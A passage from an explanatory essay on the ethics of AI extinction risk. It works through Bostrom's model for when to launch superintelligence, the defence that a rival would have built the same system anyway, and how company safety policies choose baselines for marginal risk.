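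Häggström also warns against applying a figure like 2% to each new model separately. If OpenAI is allowed to take a 2% risk of extinction with one release, it is presumably allowed to take it again with the next, and so are its competitors. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases this is about 49%, so the chance of extinction is about 51%. A company that resets its baseline just before each release would find only 2 percentage points of added risk each time, so measuring the total risk requires a fixed starting date.

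The risks may not be independent, however. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce trustworthy systems, then surviving the early releases is some evidence that later ones are safe, and the total risk could stay well below 51%. Aaronson, in *AI safety*, suggests that people would presumably recognise a slightly dangerous AI before it was too late, so the main worry is a sudden jump in danger from one model to the next. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the risk per release could rise.

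### Wrong without being harmful

Many people think it is wrong to harm someone even to bring somewhat greater benefits to others. If exposing people to risk doesn't harm them, this moral constraint doesn't directly forbid it. An AI company could then admit that it had raised everyone's chance of dying and still deny that it had harmed anyone. The law faces the same difficulty. *Risk, Death and Harm* (Adler 2003) argues that if liability requires harm, imposing an objective risk should be neither a crime nor a civil wrong. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023) favors dropping the harm requirement from negligence law.

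But hardly anyone believes that the housemate with the revolver did nothing wrong. One reply is that a constraint on harming has to guide people before they know the outcome. She couldn't have known whether the gun would fire, so a constraint that she broke only if it fired couldn't have helped her decide whether to pull the trigger. A reason not to shoot people is therefore also a reason not to take a serious risk of shooting them.

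Perry replies that people can have a right against being put at risk even though risk is not a harm. The right exists to protect our core interests, because people are less likely to injure us if they are forbidden to endanger us. Bowen proposes a right to safety, a right that others not act in ways that could easily have harmed us. He explains safety with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's comparison of two balls, one at the bottom of a hole and one balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither has fallen, but a breath of wind would knock the second one off. The sleeping housemate was like the ball on the cone. Her right is also strong, because she could easily have died.

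Under Bowen's proposal, the physicists behind the 1945 test would not have violated the right to safety, because the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire and so nobody came close to dying that way. To explain why it might still have been wrong to go ahead, we have to judge the physicists by the evidence they had, which is another option Bowen mentions. Similarly, if AI companies' systems turn out to have been safe all along, the companies may have violated nobody's right to safety but still have acted recklessly.

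Any right against risk can seem to forbid too much, since driving to work or lighting a stove puts other people in some danger. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two solutions. One is that only risks above some threshold violate the right. Aaronson's 2% could serve as such a threshold, but it would have to apply to AI development as a whole, because 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk could together be more likely than not to kill everyone.

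The other way out is to allow some risky activities but require those who carry them out to compensate the people they endanger. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's related theory that people are liable for imposing a risk as such. For most dangers, a court can wait and see who gets hurt. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so an AI company that owed people compensation for this risk would have to pay them while they were still alive and unhurt.

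## Are people alive today worse off if superintelligence is built than if it is not?

People alive today will also die without superintelligence, so the chance that AI will kill them isn't enough to determine whether building superintelligence makes them worse off. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares their prospects with and without it. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only gains and losses to particular people, here those already alive.

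Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, she can expect to live a few more months, and her small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps growing. The operation might kill her, but if it works she gains many years in better health. Given the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites, Bostrom thinks we are all in roughly her position. He prefers this comparison to the one critics of AI companies often make with Russian roulette, where playing only adds danger because anyone who refuses goes home healthy.

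The analogy suits some people better than others. A woman with terminal cancer is a lot like the heart patient. A healthy twenty-year-old is more like someone with a condition that will kill her in sixty years, and she would want to know whether surgeons will be better at the operation in ten. (The heart patient also agrees to her surgery, which few people have done with AI.)

### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, he assumes people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy young adult in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.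 If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If building superintelligence had a 90% chance of killing everyone immediately, for example, life expectancy would still be 140 years, more than three times what it is without superintelligence.

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, launching would raise life expectancy only if (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, which means a risk below 33%. The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case, then launching is better when

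*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%, while the 97% limit would rise only to 98.6%.

These limits concern people's prospects before a launch. If a launch with good odds failed, it would still have harmed everyone on the counterfactual account, because each person would lose an average of 40 years of life.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about years in the distant future. If they discount each year by 3% relative to the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Another adjustment is for diminishing returns, since most people would value ten extra years more at the end of a short life than at the end of a very long one. As Bostrom observes, few people would toss a coin that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails.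 Following studies in health economics, he models this by raising the total value of a life to the power of 0.74. His formulas then imply these limits for the choice between now and never:

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no adjustments | 97% |
| Diminishing returns | 93% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 72% |
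| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, diminishing returns | 61% |

Irving's estimate of about 50% is above one of these limits and below the other four. If he is right, whether people should prefer an immediate launch to no launch could depend on how much they care about the distant future. The typical estimate in the 2022 survey of researchers, 5%, is far below every limit in the table.

### Now or later

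A third option is to wait while researchers make AI safer. The cost is that some people will die in the meantime. At a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, the chance of surviving a five-year wait is e^(−5/40), or about 88%, so 12% of people would die first. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 20% risk, which gives everyone an 80% chance of a very long life. If the risk after five years is *p*, the chance becomes 0.88 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 80% only if *p* is below about 9%. (This ignores the years people live while they wait, but those add less than five years on average to a total of more than 1,100.)

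The rate of 1 in 40 is too high for a wait this short. If 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million die in a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people rather than 2.5%. Most people die old, but the model assumes a constant death rate, so it places many of those deaths in the next few years. At the actual rate, about 4% of people would die during a five-year wait, and the wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to below about 17%. The error matters less for long waits, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

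To find the best date for a launch, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, his formulas imply that people should wait until it has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *p*\* is about 19%. From there, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four in five of them would have survived a launch, so the delay would cost about as many lives as it saved. If the risk is already below *p*\*, the best time to launch is now. Bostrom calculates these waits:

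| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting gains little if research hardly reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very fast. A 3% discount rate lengthens most of the longer waits. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years. But if life after a launch would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want to reach that better life sooner.

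### The choice between "never" and "later"

The same launch can look good or bad depending on which alternative we compare it with. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's formulas then give these averages:

| Option | Risk at launch | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | None | 40 |
| Launch now | 50% | 700 |
| Launch in 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |

Launching superintelligence immediately gives a life expectancy 660 years longer than never launching it, but 210 years shorter than waiting. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker compares developing AI with stopping it entirely and concludes that we must develop it, since extinction would only bring forward deaths that were going to happen anyway. This argument does not count against launching in 2036, because that would delay AI rather than stop it entirely.

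The counterfactual account compares the launch with whatever would actually happen without it, which nobody knows. Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be brief could turn into a permanent ban. In the example, a pause with a chance *c* of becoming permanent gives people (1 − *c*) × 910 + *c* × 40 expected years, which is more than the 700 years from launching now as long as *c* is below about 24%. So someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions about the benefits can still favour a pause, provided she trusts governments to end it.

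Bostrom mentions that a pause could also push research to less careful developers or to the military, and that computer hardware would keep improving, so AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. He thinks the least risky pause is one where the leading company uses up its lead taking extra precautions, although he notes that such leads currently last only a few months.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Safety researchers have to work on weaker systems until one capable of superintelligence exists. They can then test that system directly and use it in their research, so he expects a burst of progress. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until the system arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, before progress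 slows again. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years. If developers could also build the system immediately instead of in five years, the best choice in the model is to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

The recommendation to hurry depends on that burst of progress, and the rates are illustrative assumptions. If having the real system helped safety researchers only a little, there would be much less reason to rush towards it. Bostrom also models developers who don't know the initial risk but can run safety tests during the pause. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

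Some people who want AI to move faster would accept a delay if it reduced the risk enough. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* supports a one-year delay that would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that would lower it by one point. Both judgements fit the arithmetic above. The essay favours acceleration on the grounds that the risk of extinction is very low and a pause probably wouldn't reduce it much, since aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use. That history is a good reason to release weaker systems and learn from their faults. It is less convincing for a system that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

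### The old, the young and the average

Averages also hide differences between people. Suppose superintelligence would add only 20 years to everyone's life. A woman with 5 years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk of death below 80%, since (1 − 0.8) × 25 = 5. Her granddaughter, who has 60 years left, would gain only if the risk were below 25%. If the launch were delayed ten years to make it safer, the grandmother would die before it happened.

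Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many philosophers hold that helping people matters more the worse off they are, which gives extra weight to the interests of the old and sick and makes the best launch date earlier. The best date is later if people who have reached about seventy have already had a full life and gain little from more years, because the young then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

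A more serious objection comes from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of people who die in a launch. The model therefore scores a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Some readers object that almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. They add that the first seems even worse to anyone who cares about future generations, since it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

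Bostrom has replied that the 97% figure only marks the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing a technology to develop, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good reasons to treat the two options differently, but they aren't part of his model. If we accept them, a rise in average life expectancy doesn't settle whether a launch is justified.

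The model also assumes that the benefits of success reach everyone and that death is the worst result of failure. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, and thinks this could make even higher risks tolerable. But survivors could end up worse off than dead, for instance if AI let a few cruel people control everyone else permanently. Even a modest chance of such an outcome could outweigh many years of extra life.

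### What people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people don't want what the model assumes they want. He imagines asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He expects, without citing a survey, that she would refuse even 1%. Decker, who doesn't cite one either, expects most people to accept some such bargain, since they already risk death every day for smaller pleasures.

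Their disagreement matters most if wellbeing consists of getting what one wants. In that case, a woman who hopes to see her grandchildren grow up but has no wish to live for centuries gains much less than 1,360 extra years' worth of wellbeing from a successful launch. If wellbeing consists of pleasure, she might gain the full amount even though she doesn't want the extra years now. Häggström calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about what they really want. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that would risk killing everyone to lengthen lives.

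Häggström's other main objection is that the model leaves out future generations, which is odd because Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people of their importance. In the paper, Bostrom leaves them for later work and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still spreading them. Bostrom has since replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out.

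Future people can affect how well off someone is today only through what she cares about, but many people do care whether humanity continues after they die. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want superintelligence launched later for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want it launched earlier for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this argument covers only people who are already alive.

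Even mild concern for later generations would make people wait much longer to launch. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they would wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should be willing to accept more.

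*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that AI systems that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so the future wouldn't be empty. That may matter to someone who values intelligent life of any kind, but it would be little comfort to someone who wants their grandchildren to have descendants.

### Cures without superintelligence

Other readers have objected that medicine might extend people's lives without superintelligence, in which case people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom models this in a scenario where the system already exists, the initial risk is 50%, and people discount the future by 3% a year. The best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rate, but 6.3 years if other medical advances have already cut the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence. With those advances and a discount rate of 1.5%, it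 is 14.9 years.

He doesn't estimate how likely such advances are, and he leaves them out of his main tables. In reply to these readers, he said that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That possibility makes the baseline of 40 years look too low for the young, who have decades to benefit from better medicine, but it makes less difference for a 90-year-old.

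The philosopher Carlsmith, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, also thinks waiting would be better for people alive today. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argues that benefits such as new medicines don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only plausible excuse is that someone else would build it anyway. In a footnote, he adds that even entirely selfish people would probably do better to delay it for at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safe.

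Carlsmith's footnote is closer to Bostrom's results than it first appears. Under Bostrom's basic timing model, it is also best to wait 2.6 years if the initial risk is 20% and research halves it every year, but only 8 months if research cuts it by 10% a year. So Carlsmith and Bostrom could compare "now" with "later" in the same way and still disagree about the date, because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds.

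### Ageing and the historical baseline

Ageing eventually leaves most people worse off than they were before. Suppose a woman's wellbeing is 70 when she is sixty and 50 when she is eighty, and that superintelligence would have kept it at 70. Her wellbeing has declined, so the historical account can count this as a harm. But it is less clear that the people who delayed superintelligence caused the decline.

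The simplest answer is that ageing caused her decline and the delay only let it continue. But people can also help to cause something by removing what would have prevented it. If a man locks a lifeguard in a shed and a swimmer drowns, nearly everyone would say that he helped to cause the swimmer's death. A government that stops companies from building superintelligence may resemble that man, while a company that stops its own research is more like a lifeguard who resigns.

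The comparison with the lifeguard works only if she would have reached the swimmer in time. Similarly, to decide whether the delay helped cause the woman's decline, we have to know whether superintelligence would otherwise have brought a treatment for ageing before she turned eighty. If the launch would have been as likely to kill her as to cure her, we can be much less confident that the delay caused her decline than we are about the locked shed.

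The historical account also leaves out most of what Bostrom's patient hopes to gain. If superintelligence restored an eighty-year-old's wellbeing from 50 to 70, she would be better off than before. But keeping a thirty-year-old at 70 for another 1,400 years would not count as a benefit on this account, and neither would a drug that merely slowed ageing. If the launch killed her, it would harm her, assuming that death counts as zero. So the launch could harm her but could not benefit her, even if the risk of death were one in a million. Yet she would have an excellent reason to accept that risk for more than a thousand extra years of life.

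## Does a developer harm anyone if a rival would have built the same system?

In November 2025 Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model, although he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in such a disaster, and that the only thing that could justify trying to build superintelligence is the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

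If a rival would have built the same system, a company that stopped might save nobody, so on the counterfactual account it does little or no harm by continuing. People at the labs often reason this way. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in posts that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi reads an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that others will go ahead regardless.

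Jacob Coxon rejected the defence that a rival would have built the same system when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation thread, he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares. He said he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, but he thought its fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, people at the labs may be too quick to believe that a rival would do the same.

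The rival might also take longer. Suppose a company's AI kills everyone, and a competitor would have built an equally deadly system two years later. On the counterfactual account, the company has still taken about two years of life from each of eight billion people, or 16 billion years in all. Researchers or governments might also have used those two years to prevent the disaster.

In online debates, some of Anthropic's defenders argue that building dangerous AI is unlike murder. A murderer's victim lives if the murderer stays at home, they say, but if one company stops, another may build the system and everyone may die anyway. But suppose a hitman shoots Paul while Rivaille stands ready to do it if he doesn't. Paul would have died even if the hitman had stayed at home, yet hardly anyone would excuse the hitman for that reason.

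### Three companies, one catastrophe

Suppose three companies are trying to build an AI that is powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, whatever happens to the others, and each is equally likely to get there first. The first one to succeed decides everybody's future, because its AI either kills everyone or prevents anyone else from building one that would. By that point, each company has a 90% chance of having failed to align its AI. With *n* companies, the chance of disaster is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, multiplied by 0.9:

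(1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

To find how much risk one company adds, we compare this figure with the figure for one company fewer.

| Companies | Chance of disaster | Added by each company | Sum of these additions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 72 points | 0 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 28.8 points | 57.6 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 8.64 points | 80.64 points |
| 5 | 89.97% | 0.12 points | 0.58 points | 89.4 points |

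With three companies, each one makes a difference only if both rivals fail to build the AI (a 4% chance) while it succeeds (80%) and gets alignment wrong (90%). The chance of this is 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 2.88%. If each company is responsible only for the risk it adds, the three are together responsible for 8.64 percentage points of the 89.28% total risk, and no company is responsible for the remaining 80.64 points.

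Each company's excuse also gets stronger as more companies join the field. With five companies, each adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, although people are in slightly more danger than with three. A company could strengthen its excuse by helping a new competitor get started.

Even so, an addition of 2.88 points means 230 million expected deaths, which is far from negligible.

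The remainder is so large because any one of the companies would probably cause the disaster on its own. If each of three companies had an independent 1% chance of causing one, the total risk would be 2.97% and each would add 0.98 points, leaving a remainder of about 0.03 points. But small risks can leave a large remainder if they all depend on the same fact. Suppose all three companies are certain to build the AI, and there is a 10% chance that the methods they share will lead to disaster whoever uses them. The total risk is 10%, and no company adds anything to it. Real AI companies use similar methods, so their risks are probably linked to some extent.

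### Judging the companies as a group

One response is to judge the companies together. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes several mistakes in "moral mathematics". One is to assume that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act can matter. This assumption implies that neither the hitman nor Rivaille acts wrongly if they both shoot Paul at the same moment, which Parfit thinks is absurd. He proposes that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

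The group, as on Feit's plural account, is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If all three companies would have built the deadly AI, the group contains all three, and together they are responsible for the whole disaster.

Under Parfit's test, a person can kill someone without counting as having harmed them. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y then kills him painlessly. If Y would have killed him even without the poison, the man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so X and Y together harm him. But suppose Y kills the man only because he is about to die anyway and killing him is the only way to save someone else. The man would then have lived if X alone had acted differently, so only X harms him.

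An AI company that would build superintelligence whatever its rivals did is like the Y who would have killed the man anyway. A company that builds it only because reckless rivals are about to, and does some good by building it, can compare itself to the Y who saves a life. But two companies can't both use this defence against each other. If each is building only because the other is, either would stop once it noticed and believed that the other had stopped. In that case, the rival would not have built the system anyway. The defence therefore requires at least one competitor that would go ahead regardless.

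Feit's plural account, which develops Parfit's idea, can give contradictory results when events combine in more complicated ways. He holds that if two events each harm someone to the same degree, the pair harms that person too. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) describe a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. Either pill alone would have cured it, but the two together also give him mild heartburn. Each pill leaves him worse off than he would have been without it, so each harms him, and on Feit's account so does the pair. But he would have been much worse off if he had taken neither, so by the same reasoning the pair benefits him, and nothing can both harm and benefit a person overall.

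As with the pills, two AI companies might race each other and cause accidents that neither would have caused alone, but still leave people better off than if neither had existed. In the example with three deadly systems, the contradiction doesn't arise, because having fewer companies never makes anyone worse off.

An objection in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (Petersson 2018) applies more directly to the AI example. Petersson imagines a journal that rejects any paper that either of its two reviewers votes against, and both vote against his paper. Neither vote makes a difference, since the other is enough. Parfit and Feit would conclude that the two votes together harm him. But if the reviewers had not both voted against the paper, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected it. So the two votes together make no difference either. Petersson suggests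 that people miss this because they imagine accomplices, who would either both act or both hold back.

Similarly, if the three AI companies had not all built superintelligence, most likely one would have dropped out and the others would have carried on, leaving everyone in nearly as much danger. The group makes a large difference only if we compare the real world with one where none of the companies builds it. That comparison is realistic if the companies could agree not to build it or a government could stop them, but much less so if they can't trust each other and nobody can make them stop.

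Judging the companies as a group also doesn't help much if others would take their place. Suppose a fourth company would have built the deadly AI if the three had stopped. People would be no better off without the three, so by Parfit's test the three no longer count as a group that harms anyone. We would have to include the fourth company, although it has built nothing.

### Who causes the disaster?

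Zhou defends the causal historical account of harm. On this account, if death counts as a wellbeing of zero, a company whose AI kills everyone has harmed them, whatever a rival would have done. Similarly, if two fires are heading for a house, the person whose fire reaches it first harms the owner.

This account attributes all of the risk in the example to individual companies. The chance that someone builds the AI is 99.2%, and the three companies are equally likely to be first, so each has a 33.07% chance of being first. The AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone if it is built, so each company has a 29.76% chance of being the one that kills everyone. These chances add up to the full 89.28%.

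But if a company stops, its own chance of killing everyone falls by 29.76 percentage points, while everybody's chance of dying falls by only 2.88. The rest of the danger passes to its rivals. Parfit thinks we should decide what to do by looking at the difference we make. If you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that somebody else will save the life if you don't, you should save the arm. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to protect people should base its decision on the 2.88 points, even if its employees would feel less guilty if a rival caused the disaster.

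Causation seems more important after the event. If an AI system killed a million people, the survivors would blame the company that built it, even if a competitor had been a month away from building the same system. On the historical account, the competitor has harmed nobody, despite taking the same risk with the same evidence. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, considers two men who attempt similar murders, one of whom fails by luck. He argues that they are equally to blame, because blame depends on what people intend and try to do. AI companies aren't trying to kill anyone, but if we extend this view to recklessness, the competitor is as much to blame as the company that built the system.

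### The careful competitor

Carlsmith defends Anthropic by comparing the AI industry with and without it, and he feels worse about the industry without it. He thinks the company is unusually likely to share safety research, publicise alarming behaviour by AI models and support the right regulations. He is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic makes things better, partly because it also intensifies the race and partly because its staff would be doing something else if it didn't exist. He is also wary of relying on it to do good things that would cripple it commercially.

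In the example, a careful company could reduce the danger. Suppose it has a 70% chance of getting alignment wrong, while the other two still have a 90% chance.

| Who is building | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two careless companies and the careful one | 82.7% |
| Two careless companies | 86.4% |
| Nobody | 0% |

By taking part, the careful company lowers the risk by 3.7 percentage points, because about a third of the time it builds the AI before its more dangerous rivals do. It would lower the risk as long as its own chance of failure was below about 81%. It has to be more than slightly safer than its rivals because a third competitor also makes it more likely that somebody builds the AI. On the counterfactual comparison, people are safer because this company exists. But it also has a 23% chance of being the company that kills them all, which would be a harm on the causal historical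 account.

This assumes that the careful company doesn't affect how its rivals behave. If competition from it made them hurry, and their chance of getting alignment wrong rose from 90% to 96%, the total risk with all three companies would be 86.6%, slightly higher than without the careful one. Coxon told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, which could make the careful company less careful too.

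The comparison also leaves out the possibility that a company's decision to stop would influence the others. By the time of his 1988 draft, Parfit had come to think that his earlier appeal to groups was a mistake, and that the likely effects of each person's own act can explain what people ought to do. If stopping alone can't make things worse, even the slightest chance that enough others will stop too is a reason to stop. An ordinary company in the example has a stronger reason, because it lowers the risk even if no other company stops.

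The careful company is in a harder position, because the risk rises from 82.7% to 86.4% if it stops alone and falls to zero if everyone stops. Let *q* be the chance that both rivals would follow it. Stopping reduces the overall risk if

(1 − *q*) × 86.4 < 82.7, so *q* > 4.3%

With these figures, the careful company should stop if there is even a 5% chance that the others would follow. The required chance would be higher if the rivals might start again later, if a newcomer might replace them, if we counted the benefits of a successful launch, or if the careful company were much safer than its rivals. For example, if its chance of failure were 50%, its presence would lower the total risk to about 76%, and *q* would have to be above 12%.

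People disagree about how rivals would respond if one developer stopped. Some critics of Anthropic say that if it closed a business worth billions for fear of causing human extinction, the public and the staff of other labs would take the danger far more seriously. Its defenders expect the other labs to carry on much as before. No frontier lab has closed for this reason, so neither side has much evidence.

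Besides stopping alone or racing, a company can offer to stop if the others do, which in the example adds no risk if they refuse. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes the companies as moving at full speed while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. Coxon is optimistic about agreements between American labs to slow down, which he thinks became more viable after the attack on Hugging Face. He expects that preventing a global race would be harder and might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

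Some people argue that each company should stop even without an agreement. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by competing whatever the others do, but all would do better if none competed. They conclude that a company should follow the policy it would want every participant to follow. Carlsmith replies that some current and potential participants seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does. Their decisions aren't linked to Anthropic's in the way the argument requires, so Anthropic can't bring about a general halt by stopping.

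This reply is convincing when rivals really are that determined, but a company looking for a reason to continue can easily overestimate how many are. Coxon says entering the race should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better path. Carlsmith himself thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out without waiting for anyone else and concentrate on campaigning or on alignment research that it gives away, though he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

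### No added harm and no wrong

A company may act wrongly even if it adds no harm. Parfit consistently held that two people who shoot the same man both act wrongly, but he changed his explanation. In 1984 he argued that they act wrongly because they harm the man together. By 1988 he thought it was enough that each had reason to believe his own shot would kill. If the two had agreed to shoot, each also made it more likely that the other would. Petersson denies that either the individuals or the group do harm in such cases, but likewise thinks we can hold people responsible on other grounds.

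A developer's motives matter too. Carlsmith notes that people can easily misuse the claim that others will build superintelligence anyway, for example when they mainly want to be part of the action. A researcher who joins a lab to make its systems safer and one who joins for the excitement may be equally right about what rivals would do, but only the first has a reason that could justify joining.

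Making people safer on balance also doesn't by itself entitle a company to build a dangerous system. Critics of Anthropic compare it to a surgeon who performs a risky operation on a dying woman without asking her. Even if the operation improves her chances, most people would say that he needed her consent, and the public hasn't consented to superintelligence. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because she can't be asked, but the public can be asked, and many people have said that they object.

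Defenders of the company cite nuclear weapons in reply. A country that keeps them adds to the risk of nuclear war, yet plenty of people who want every country to disarm wouldn't want their own to do so alone. This is a good objection to a rule against doing anything that might lead to extinction. It is less helpful to AI companies, because a country with nuclear weapons can deter an enemy from using its own, while a second AI lab doesn't deter the first from building superintelligence. Voters in a democracy can also remove a government whose nuclear policy they dislike, but not the head of a private company.

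Carlsmith thinks that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of them build superintelligence with current knowledge. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. These views are consistent because a government and a company have different options. A government that could stop all three companies in the example would eliminate the 89.28% risk, while a government that could stop only one careless company would lower it by 2.88 percentage points.

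## Which baseline do AI companies and laws use when they measure risk?

Several AI companies' safety policies include comparisons with rivals, which can affect how carefully a company guards its models. The policies distinguish absolute risk, the whole risk that a system or an industry poses, from marginal risk, the risk that one system adds to a stated baseline. If terrorists have a 3% chance of making a certain weapon without a new model and a 4% chance with it, the absolute risk is 4% and the model's marginal risk is 1 percentage point.

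Companies have a practical reason to measure marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can compare two situations even when they are unsure of the absolute risk in either. For example, a company can test whether biology students plan a dangerous experiment better with its model than without it. The result depends on what the students without the model have instead, which might be textbooks alone, the AI models of 2023, the company's previous model, or a rival's latest one.

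### Ten small steps

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. Alaga and Chen reviewed companies' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

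The choice of baseline matters more as companies release more models. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe was 1% in 2023, and each of ten later releases adds one percentage point.

| Release | Total risk | Added since the previous release | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Fifth | 6% | 1 point | 5 points |
| Tenth | 11% | 1 point | 10 points |

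A company that refuses to add more than two points would approve only the first two releases on the pre-AI baseline, but all ten on the post-AI baseline. Alaga and Chen warn that every model can look safe this way while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the problem "risk creep".

A post-AI baseline can hide even more risk when several companies release similar models. If one company has already released a model that helps terrorists, a second company can release an equally dangerous one and find that it adds no risk. A pre-AI baseline can overstate how much risk a release adds. If ten releases each add one point of risk, this baseline attributes all ten points to the tenth release, although nine would remain if the company cancelled that release.

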